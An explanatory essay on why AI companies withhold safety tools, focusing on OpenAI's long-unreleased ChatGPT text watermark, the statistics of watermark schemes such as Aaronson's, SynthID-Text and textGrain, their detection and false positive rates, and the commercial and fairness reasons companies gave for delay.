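# Why AI companies withhold safety tools that would hurt their own products

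## What does it mean for an AI company to withhold a safety tool?

In the early 2020s OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, developed a text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a chatbot's word choices that readers cannot see but anyone with a secret key can test for. OpenAI had still not released the tool by August 2024, though it had been ready for about a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The company did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, when *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presented it as a response to the EU AI Act.

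A company withholds a safety tool when it has a working one and does not use it, does not publish it, or does not let outsiders use it. A safety tool is anything that helps people prevent or notice harm from an AI system. This definition leaves out motive because companies withhold tools for both good and bad reasons, and outsiders can often tell that a tool went unused long before they can tell why. Commercial withholding is the narrower case in which a company withholds a tool because it would lose users or fall behind its rivals by releasing it.

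### The tools and who pays for them

A provenance tool shows where a text, image or recording came from. Watermarks do this, and so does signed metadata, a hard-to-fake record that travels with a file. OpenAI attaches such records to its images under C2PA, an open standard for describing how someone made and edited a file. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of a user who generates a picture of a caterpillar and later adds a Santa hat. The record lists both steps.

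A misuse classifier is a model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks harmful use. For example, it might check each question sent to a chatbot and block a request for nerve-agent instructions before the chatbot answers.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and the term covers the method, the questions and the results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran safety evaluations on each other's publicly available systems and then both posted about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests, but that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models.

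Most of the people who benefit from these tools do not pay for the product. A watermark helps the teacher who reads an essay and the editor who buys an article, but the subscriber who generated the text gets little from it and may prefer that nobody could tell. In OpenAI's surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) quotes from the Wall Street Journal, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival did not. Survey answers can overstate what people go on to do, but Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions on learning that Anthropic would watermark its text. It also describes users' fear that others would mistake their own writing for a machine's.

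Economists call this kind of mismatch an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. A misuse classifier benefits the potential victims of an attack, most of whom have never dealt with the company. The company pays to run the extra model, and the classifier sometimes blocks harmless customers, such as a chemistry student with a homework question. Who benefits from an evaluation is harder to predict because it depends on the result. A good result helps the company sell its product, while a bad one helps buyers and regulators but hurts the company, so a company that is free to choose has reason to publish the good ones.

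In a collective-action problem, all firms would gain if all adopted a tool, but each loses by adopting it alone. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reads the watermark case roughly this way. A determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark, so a firm that is alone in marking its text loses customers and catches few cheats. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) likewise argues that early adopters risk losing users to competitors who offer unmarked text. But an externality can exist without a collective-action problem, since a company with no rivals might still refuse a tool that its paying customers dislike.

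Some of the harm from a detector or classifier falls on people who have done nothing wrong. It is usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that are wrongly flagged. OpenAI warned in 2024 that even a low rate would produce a large total of false positives across large volumes of text. Its target rate for its 2026 text detector is 1%, and the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). At those rates, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many passages are watermarked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 such passages, 100 of them watermarked. The detector flags about 80 of the watermarked passages and 9 of the other 900, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 are watermarked, it flags 8 of those and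 about 10 others, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

### Building, using, publishing and sharing

A company decides whether to build a safety tool, whether to use it in its product, whether to publish the method, and whether to let outsiders use it. Reports that a company "has" a tool, or has "released" it, can conflate these four decisions. Each has its own drawbacks. Using a watermark, for example, may drive customers away, and publishing the method may help a competitor or someone who wants to remove the mark. Letting outsiders use the detector, the program that tests content for the watermark, exposes the company to complaints about every wrong answer.

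Text watermarks show how much the four decisions can differ. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes text marking that applies worldwide and a detector in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. Anthropic's checker for file metadata is free to everyone. OpenAI's access rules are similar. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public checker for OpenAI's images, which the company later extended to audio, but only approved applicants can use its text detector. The table leaves out the decision to build because all the tools in it exist.

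| Tool | In use? | Method published? | Who can check content? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text watermark, August 2024 | No | OpenAI confirmed that it existed, without technical details | Nobody; there was no marked text to check | OpenAI |
| OpenAI text watermark, October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in stages; opt-in for developers elsewhere | Technical report; open-source release planned | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Rijo |
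| OpenAI image and audio marks, 2026 | Yes | In part: C2PA is an open standard | Anyone | OpenAI |
| Claude text watermark, 2026 | Yes, worldwide on supported models | Yes: a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations | Anthropic |
| Google's SynthID-Text in Gemini | Yes | Yes, with public code | Applicants whom Google approves | Nemecek and colleagues |

A company can publish a watermarking method without giving others the means to check its output for the watermark. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French developer Mistral in December 2026, describes a watermark and the mathematics of its detector, with computer-checked proofs. Readers can reproduce the scheme on another model, but they need a provider's secret key to test a passage for that provider's watermark.

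A company that watermarks its text but gives the detector only to approved bodies has only partly stopped withholding. An approved newspaper can check a suspicious article, but an ordinary reader can't check a product review. The public benefits more than it would with no watermark, but less than it would if anyone could use the detector. OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives, a concern the arithmetic above supports. Keeping the detector private also spares the company public arguments about its errors.

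### Tools that fail and secrets that protect

A company that drops a safety tool because it doesn't work is not withholding it. For example, Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and discontinued it that July because of low accuracy.

It can be hard to say whether a safety tool is "working". OpenAI said in August 2024 that its text watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that a bad actor could easily defeat it, for instance by running the text through a translation system or having a second model reword it. Such a watermark would catch a student who pastes in an answer but miss a propagandist who takes a minute to disguise the text. The fairer standard is whether a tool does at least one of the jobs people want from it at a tolerable error rate. A tool that meets this standard can have serious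 flaws and still count as withheld, though those flaws bear on whether the company was right to withhold it.

Withholding for security is a different case, because the tool or finding works and publishing it would cause harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. Outsiders cannot see these evaluation results, so this meets the definition of withholding. But the secrecy protects people who still rely on the weak systems, and the companies told the public that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to newer standards without them.

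Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year supports the security explanation. In July it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in production, so attackers had nothing to gain from their publication. In December, when attackers did stand to gain, Anthropic withheld its methods. Outsiders still have to take the December findings largely on trust, because they can't judge whether the secrecy is broader than necessary without seeing what it covers.

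Companies can also cite security as a reason to withhold tools for which that reason is weaker. Nemecek and colleagues accept that a fully open watermark detector would help attackers, who could revise a text until the watermark was no longer detected or write one that falsely seemed to carry it. They propose that the company keep the keys secret and the system under its control, while allowing the public a limited number of checks and accredited auditors a larger number. If this arrangement is workable, security justifies limiting outsiders' access but not refusing it altogether.

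### What the evidence can show

Leaked documents are the most direct evidence of what companies know and decide in private. The Wall Street Journal based its account of the OpenAI watermark on internal documents its reporters saw and on unnamed sources, so readers cannot check the context of its quotes. Court filings can also make internal records public, though each side's lawyers select the passages that help their case.

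It is easier to check what a company said than whether it left anything out. OpenAI confirmed its unreleased watermark in an update dated 4 August 2024, the same date as the Journal's article. It named two concerns, easy circumvention and possible stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language, but did not mention its surveys of users. Those concerns may still have been sincere. The Journal, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, describes employees who wavered between a commitment to transparency and a wish to attract and keep users. A company or a person can have several motives at once, and a decision to wait does not show which was decisive.

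Outside tests can measure a safety tool without settling why a company withheld it. The clearest examples of their value come from other industries. Nemecek and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years until a third party measured their emissions on the road. With AI, outsiders often cannot access what they want to measure. When the same researchers tested Google's text watermark, they had no access to detection scores for Gemini, the deployed product, so they used Gemma, Google's open model family, instead. Their results are therefore informative about the watermarking method but only suggestive about Gemini. Outside tests also cannot reveal a tool that a company has never mentioned.

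Withheld safety tools are hard to count because the known cases are those that somebody leaked, sued over or published, which favours large companies and tools that interest journalists. A count misses firms that quietly shelved a classifier. It also misses firms that foresaw the commercial cost and never built the tool, which fall outside the definition even though the public is no better protected. The known cases can also make companies look worse than they are, since a sensible decision to hold back an unreliable tool makes a poor news story. Nobody can therefore say what share of finished safety tools companies withhold, or whether that share is rising.

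We mostly have to infer companies' motives, and the best time to do so is when incentives change but the technology does not. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says plainly that it watermarks text to comply with the EU AI Act. This is good evidence of why the company started, but much weaker evidence of why it hadn't started before. Anthropic could have adopted the underlying method sooner, since Google DeepMind published it in 2024, but the announcement doesn't explain whether the delay was due to fear of losing customers, other engineering priorities or doubts about the watermark's usefulness.

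## How does a text watermark work, and how reliable is it?

A company that doubts whether its watermark works has a legitimate reason not to use it. How justified that doubt is depends on the mathematics of the method and the kind of text being checked. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a watermarking scheme for the company in 2022 and described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The watermarks that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now use all build on the same idea.

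### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model gives every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 of them in the GPT models of 2022) a probability of coming next, and the software around the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said that GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". But in an example from Anthropic, "grey" and "overcast" are both plausible after "The weather today was cold and", so the choice between them depends on the random draw.

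Aaronson's scheme replaces this chance with numbers that look random but come from a secret key:

1. The software takes the last few tokens of the text so far and adds a candidate for the next one. In 2023 Aaronson used strings of five tokens, so four from the text and one candidate.
2. It feeds the string and the key into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results nobody without the key can tell from chance. The result is a number r between 0 and 1.
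3. It does this for every candidate. Each candidate now has a probability p from the model and a number r from the key.
4. It picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p).
5. Later, a detector that has the key recalculates r for every token in a passage and adds up −ln(1−r).

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.399, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.399), or about 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". An absurd word such as "sugary", with a probability of 0.001, would almost never be chosen. Even if the key gave it 0.99, its score would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

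The exponent 1/p keeps each word exactly as likely as the model made it. Taking logarithms shows that picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random p times a minute on average. The software in effect sets one alarm for each candidate word and picks the word whose alarm rings first. The rates add up to one, so the chance that a given alarm rings first is its rate, p. Over many sentences, the software picks "grey" 60% of the time, just as it would without the watermark. A reader could notice a difference only by breaking the pseudorandom function.

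### What the detector adds up

The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model, because r depends only on the key and on tokens in the passage. In text written without the key, each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(1−r) has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For 200 tokens, the total therefore averages 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Marked text scores higher because the software tends to choose tokens with a large r.

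The size of the increase depends on how much choice the model had. When the model is certain of the next token, the software picks that token whatever its r, so it adds 1 to the total on average, as in unmarked text. When two tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one with the larger r, and the average contribution rises to 1.5. If all 200 tokens offer such a choice, the marked passage averages 300, about 7 standard deviations above unmarked text. If only one in five does, the average is 160 × 1 + 40 × 1.5 = 220, only 1.4 standard deviations above unmarked text.

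The table extends the example to longer passages. The last column is for a detector that flags a text only if fewer than 1% of unmarked texts would score as high.

| Passage | Unmarked average | Marked average | Gap in standard deviations | Marked passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, every token a free choice | 200 | 300 | 7.1 | Nearly all |
| 200 tokens, one in five a free choice | 200 | 220 | 1.4 | About 16% |
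| 400 tokens, one in five a free choice | 400 | 440 | 2.0 | About a third |
| 5,000 tokens, one in five a free choice | 5,000 | 5,500 | 7.1 | Nearly all |

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable error rate and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the model's choices are. A passage with a fifth of the entropy per token therefore needs 25 times the length to give equally strong evidence. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million takes only about three times as much text. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson said in the 2022 lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

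A watermark's reliability therefore depends on the text's length and freedom of word choice, and many of the texts people care about are short or constrained. A list of prime numbers carries almost no mark. Neither does a human essay that a chatbot has only proofread, because only the few corrections can carry the mark. How well code can be watermarked is disputed. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of a watermark because much of it must be exact. Aaronson is more optimistic. He replied to a reader of the blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that programmers can name variables and order their sums in many equally valid ways. The reader answered that models copy the conventions of existing code and that formatting tools remove much of the remaining choice. Both can be right, because a new program leaves far more choices open than a small fix to an old one.

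Watermarks may become harder to detect as AI models improve. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger or more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow those choices further. A detector that worked well on an older model might therefore need longer passages to work as well on its successor.

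### Google's tournament

The same paper, published in *Nature*, introduced SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. SynthID-Text also uses a key to pick tokens, but chooses them through a knockout tournament.

In the paper's illustration, the software draws eight tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and sorts them into pairs. It uses the key and the four preceding tokens to give each token a score of 0 or 1. The token with the higher score wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random. The software then pairs the four winners and gives them new scores, and does the same with the remaining two. The final winner becomes the next token. Google DeepMind's experiments generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament that size would require more than a billion entrants per token, so the software can instead calculate directly how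 the rounds change the probabilities. The simplest detector averages the scores over all rounds and tokens. The average should be near 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

A match between two entrants does not favour any word on average. Suppose a word has probability p. Both entrants are that word with probability p², in which case it is sure to win. Exactly one entrant is that word with probability 2p(1−p), and the random scores then give it an even chance. Its overall chance of winning is therefore p² + p(1−p) = p. This no longer holds with three or more entrants per match. The paper describes that version for cases where strong detection matters more than quality, but Google did not choose it for Gemini.

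In tests on open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in passages of the same length, especially where the model had little choice of next token. The tournament added only 0.57% to the time an open model took to generate each token, so slower generation is a weak reason for withholding this kind of watermark.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Google tested whether its watermark affected users' ratings of answers by randomly sending some Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant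 preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

This is strong evidence against any broad loss of quality, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable and people were using the chatbot for their own purposes. It is weaker evidence about particular kinds of writing, because most users never rate an answer and an overall average could hide a small effect on poetry, for example. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

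Dathathri and colleagues do report one drawback, less variety between answers, which would not show up in ratings of single answers either. The same key and preceding tokens produce the same numbers, so a person who asks for a slogan in ten separate chats may get ten slogans that are more alike than they would be without the watermark. SynthID-Text reduces variety less than Aaronson's scheme does for the same strength of detection. Within an answer, a recurring phrase would trigger the same bias each time and could send the model into a loop, so the software switches the watermark off whenever the preceding tokens have already occurred in the response.

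Many users remain unconvinced. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on the reaction to Claude's watermark, lists loss of quality as one of four common complaints.

One family of watermarks raises the probability of a set of words that the key selects, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have used less. The technology writer John Gruber, whom a reader quotes beneath Aaronson's 2026 post, does not see how word choices can carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. His objection is sound for this family, but not for Aaronson's scheme or the two-entrant tournament. Under those schemes, a marked answer differs from the one the user would otherwise have received, but both are random draws from a vast number of about equally good answers.

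### OpenAI's figures for textGrain

OpenAI's 2026 watermark, textGrain, is meant to restore some of the lost variety. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, whereas in textGrain the key only biases the random choice, within a limit that its designers call an entropy budget. The same prompt can therefore still produce different answers.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that this design makes the mark harder to detect in some texts. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token as one minus the probability of the likeliest token, and ask how small it can be before no detector can find the mark in a very long text. For an unedited text of n tokens, Aaronson's mark stays detectable as long as this uncertainty shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The basic version of textGrain needs it to shrink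 more slowly than 1/√n, so its mark is undetectable in some highly predictable texts where Aaronson's can still be found. Aaronson's mark has this advantage only with a sophisticated detector. If the detector simply adds up scores, as in the worked example, the two schemes have the same limit. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that keeps some randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so preserving variety need not make a mark this hard to detect. Their results describe what happens as texts grow very long and can't be used to predict a detection rate for a school essay.

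The best detection figures are OpenAI's own. Rijo reports that, with a false positive target of 1%, the detection rate for psychology passages is 80% at about 150 words (200 tokens) and about 95% at twice that length. Aaronson's scheme would detect about 80% of 200-token passages if a little under half the tokens were free choices between two words. OpenAI said that rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where wording is less flexible. It also said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID, but published no figures for that comparison.

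Editing reduces detection more than short length does. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Changing one token affects every string that contains it, so in a scheme with five-token strings, changing a random quarter of the tokens leaves only 0.75^5, or about 24%, of the strings intact. Changing one token in twenty leaves about 77%. Aaronson's 2022 claim that the signal survives if someone inserts or deletes a few words is therefore consistent with OpenAI's test, in which heavier editing mostly removed it. textGrain's strings may differ in length, but the same reasoning applies to any mark that depends on neighbouring words.

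Aaronson told the AXRP podcast in 2023 that he did not know how to make a watermark survive thorough rewriting or translation. Researchers have since tried to mark the underlying ideas of a text instead of its words. Aaronson thinks this will make watermarks harder to remove, but cites a theoretical result suggesting that no text watermark can be foolproof. Readers of his post questioned that result's assumption that small edits can turn any good version of a text into any other.

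### What "99.9%" meant

OpenAI's 2026 figures look poor beside the 99.9% effectiveness that made its earlier, unreleased watermark famous. The Wall Street Journal reported that figure in 2024, with a condition that the newsletter *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector* summarises as "when sufficient new text is generated". Other outlets dropped the condition. BGR, for example, wrote that the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text.

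The claim "99.9% effective with sufficient text" leaves out how much text is sufficient, what the text was about, whether anyone had edited it and how often the detector flagged human writing. The worked example shows how much the first two matter. At a false positive rate of 1%, Aaronson's scheme finds 99.9% of marked passages once they reach about 130 tokens, if every token is a free choice between two words. If only one token in five is such a choice, the passages must reach about 3,000 tokens. Both results fit the claim, but a teacher checking a one-page essay would have enough text only in the first case.

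It is also unclear whether the 99.9% figure is the share of marked texts that the detector finds, as BGR assumed, or the confidence one can have in a positive result. Aaronson used it in the second sense when he told AXRP that a detector could identify a watermark "with 99.9% confidence or something like that". A detector could be that reliable when it flags a text and still miss most short passages, so the 2024 and 2026 figures don't show that OpenAI's technology got worse. The 2026 figures are more useful because they come with a text length, a subject and a false positive rate. The 99.9% figure alone doesn't show that the earlier tool, which OpenAI held back, was ready for classrooms.

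### False accusations and software that guesses from style

A detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 10 of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves. If each student submits 20 essays over a degree and the errors are independent, about 18% of honest students will be wrongly flagged at least once.

The company can demand stronger evidence, but it will then miss more marked text. In the example with 200 tokens and one free choice in five, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of marked passages found from about 16% to about 4%. Dathathri and colleagues suggest letting the detector return "cannot tell" when the score is inconclusive. This keeps error rates low for the passages it classifies, and a teacher may prefer that answer to a guess.

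Watermark detectors have a major advantage in fairness, because a person without the key cannot write in a way that reliably matches the watermark. Plain prose, odd grammar or a limited vocabulary should therefore not by itself make a false flag more likely. The company can also work out the false positive rate in advance, because it knows how the scores of unmarked text are distributed. These advantages don't hold if a human author quotes a long marked passage or if someone forges the mark.

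Software such as Pangram or GPTZero has no watermark key and guesses from style whether AI wrote a text. According to Anthropic, the signs such software looks for include overused words such as "quietly" and stock sentence patterns. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) evaluates these tools by how often they flag human writing and how often they miss AI text. Both rates depend on whose writing is being checked. Dathathri and colleagues note that style detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Aaronson told AXRP that early versions also flagged Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as possibly AI-written.

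In 2023 Aaronson expected detectors that judge style to get worse as models became better at imitating people. The opposite may have happened for some models. A reader of his 2026 post quotes an account of Pangram according to which today's chatbots are easier to spot than GPT-2 or GPT-3, because later training makes them favour particular ways of writing more strongly. Aaronson now sends colleagues who worry about cheating to Pangram as a first line of defence. Another reader objected that Pangram had labelled parts of his wife's children's book as AI-written, in no pattern he could understand. One anecdote is little evidence of the error rate, but it shows how hard it is for an accused author to contest a judgement of style.

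However, style detectors can examine text from any model, even without its maker's cooperation. If a watermark detector finds nothing, the text may still come from another company's chatbot, an open model without a watermark, or the same chatbot if the passage is too short to test.

A company could detect its model's text without statistics by storing everything the model writes and searching the archive on request. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and saw two problems. The search results could reveal how other people had used the chatbot, and a match would prove little for text that anyone might produce, such as the first hundred primes.

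Even a correct flag can mislead readers about how much of a text is an AI's work. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will test positive even though the argument is entirely her own.

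## Why did OpenAI keep its ChatGPT watermark unreleased?

OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark, built by Hendrik Kirchner, before it released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Scott Aaronson, who designed the scheme, described it to students earlier that month and said he hoped to see it in future GPT releases. He thought most harmful uses of a language model depend on hiding its involvement, so a watermark would work against most of them at once. He also thought a cheap and harmless watermark could become an industry standard, much as the big search engines agreed to respect robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask them not to index a site. But he warned that companies might follow such a standard only while a few responsible ones were years ahead of everyone else.

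One student asked him to delay the tool until May 2026, after graduation. That month, OpenAI began adding an invisible watermark to its images, but ChatGPT's text still had none.

### The weaker detector that OpenAI did release

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a different tool, a classifier that guessed from a text's style whether AI had written it. Kirchner and Aaronson wrote the announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), with two colleagues. On OpenAI's "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of those written by AI and 9% of those written by people. At those rates, if a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI published the two rates, told people not to base decisions mainly on the tool,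 and said it wanted to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), the company explained that it had also worried people would rely on the tool for consequential decisions despite its stated limitations. It concluded that users may overlook such limitations and place false confidence in a result.

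This experience helps explain OpenAI's later caution about detectors. But in early 2023 the company published a tool that missed about three quarters of the AI text in its own test, so high accuracy standards don't explain why it held back a better one then. The two tools also differed commercially. The classifier was meant to catch text from any company's model, so a student who feared it had nothing to gain by leaving ChatGPT, whereas a watermark would have exposed only ChatGPT's users.

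### What OpenAI asked the public and its users

In April 2023, while the classifier was still online, OpenAI surveyed the general public and its own users. The results are known only from internal documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, and Willison quotes the newspaper's wording. In the worldwide survey, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This may be the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study for Partnership on AI. In the survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would cause false accusations of AI use, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

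The question behind the 30% figure therefore assumed a rival without a watermark, but several news outlets changed its meaning. TechSpot left out the rival, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), which reported that a detector would put off nearly a third of users. Futurism mentioned the rival but wrote that these users would stop using ChatGPT, when they had said only that they would use it less.

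OpenAI asked users how they would respond if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't, so the 30% figure measures how many people might move some of their work to an unmarked competitor. A question that didn't mention a rival would have measured how much people disliked watermarks in general, and a high figure would have worried even a company with no competitors. To separate dislike of watermarks from willingness to switch, OpenAI would also have had to ask what users would do if every chatbot marked its text. The published accounts give no such result, so the 30% figure can't show how many users would have accepted a watermark they couldn't avoid.

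The two surveys are compatible, since people can want a way to detect AI text and still prefer that nobody detect theirs, and about 70% of the users did not say they would use ChatGPT less. Still, the company had reason to take the other 30% seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* describes the respondents as loyal users and reports that those who objected did so mainly because the technology could detect cheating and plagiarism.

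The 69% figure is weaker evidence about the watermark because it concerns cheating detection in general, and the detectors people knew in April 2023 mostly estimated from style whether AI had written a text. OpenAI's own detector had wrongly flagged 9% of human texts in the company's test. Users had good reason to distrust such tools, but a watermark's owner can set a much lower false positive rate. Even if their distrust was unjustified for the watermark, OpenAI could still have lost business because of it.

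### Two years of argument inside the company

OpenAI's staff argued about the watermark for roughly two years. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI delays release of anti-cheating tool*, those who wanted to release it said the benefits outweighed the risks, because students could now produce an essay in seconds and teachers had a serious problem. Futurism quotes the Journal as saying that the survey of users "loomed large" over later discussions. Staff also considered a compromise of giving the detector only to educators, or to outside companies that help schools identify AI-written work.

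According to The Decoder, OpenAI discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted an internal plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject. It feared that without such a plan it would risk its "credibility as responsible actors". The Decoder's summary is consistent with OpenAI wanting a law that would also bind its rivals, or wanting to prevent one.

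The Journal published its story on 4 August 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that the watermark existed. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool*, a spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it carried important risks. She defended a deliberate approach, citing the complexities involved and the likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI".

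OpenAI also did not publish a paper on the method in these years, but that delay seems to have had an innocent cause. Aaronson told his 2022 audience that he would share details soon. In his August 2026 blog post, he says that he himself "shirked" this duty, and that by the time he sat down to write, other researchers had absorbed his scheme and moved beyond it. He had also given many talks about it, including one at Anthropic. Rivals could therefore learn how the watermark worked while OpenAI was still deciding whether to use it.

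### Do the stated reasons justify leaving text unmarked?

A company can watermark its model's text and keep the detector to itself. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one use for this. Training on too much machine-written text can make models worse, so a developer could use the watermark to filter its own model's output out of the training data without sharing the detector. Objections to letting people check text therefore don't necessarily apply to marking it, and most of the reasons OpenAI gave in August 2024 are about checking.

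OpenAI's main technical objection was that determined users could easily remove the mark. It said they could translate the text, reword it with another model, or ask the chatbot to insert a special character between every two words and then delete those characters. Deleting the characters changes every short string of tokens that the detector scores, leaving almost no signal to detect.

This weakness matters little when people don't try to remove the mark, and Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort". Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says the goal is to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, and it expects little of watermarks in high-stakes settings.

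OpenAI was less strict with images than with text. In early 2024 it began attaching C2PA metadata to every image from DALL·E 3, its image model. Yet it acknowledged in the Partnership on AI case study that even unsophisticated people could remove such metadata, for instance by taking a screenshot. OpenAI considered images and audio riskier than text at the time, which might justify using a weak tool for images first, but does not explain why easy removal should rule out a text watermark.

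Easy removal is a better reason to restrict the detector, because open access helps people remove or forge the mark. Aaronson told Axios that OpenAI was wary from the beginning of a public web page for checking text because attackers could use it too. On the AXRP podcast in 2023, he said that ideally anyone could check for the mark but only the company could insert it. He did not know how to build such a scheme.

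The removal problem would be milder for a company with no rivals. Its users could still translate a text or delete special characters, but they couldn't reword it with a competitor's model or use an unmarked chatbot instead.

OpenAI worried that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people who write in a second language, which could happen even if the detector never made a mistake. Gizmodo instead linked the concern to the bias that other AI detectors have shown against such writers. A reader of Language Log describes a colleague, a science professor in the United States who is fluent in English but not a native speaker. He has ChatGPT draft his routine emails and then edits them, which saves him a lot of time. A watermark detector might correctly flag those emails, but a recipient who took the flag as a sign of laziness or dishonesty would be judging him unfairly. Liu and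 colleagues raise the same problem and suggest a watermark that carries more information than a yes or no.

The professor is harmed only if somebody can check his emails for the watermark. If OpenAI kept the detector private, the watermark would not stigmatise him now, though OpenAI could release the detector years later and expose what he had already written. His case is therefore mainly an argument for limiting who can use the detector and what they may do with the results. The concern would be at least as strong for a company with no rivals, because he would have no unmarked chatbot to switch to. This makes it the reason most likely to be sincere and unrelated to competition. OpenAI said its own research supported the concern, but its update gave no details.

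OpenAI's warning about the total number of false positives is also about checking, since a watermark that nobody checks produces no flags at all.

OpenAI's research into metadata as an alternative was no reason to leave a finished text watermark switched off. The company favoured metadata because a cryptographic signature produces no false positives, but it described its research on text metadata as early-stage. Such metadata would also normally be lost when someone copies a paragraph into an essay or email, because the record is attached to the file. A company can also use both methods, as OpenAI did for images in 2026, when it added a watermark because metadata often gets lost.

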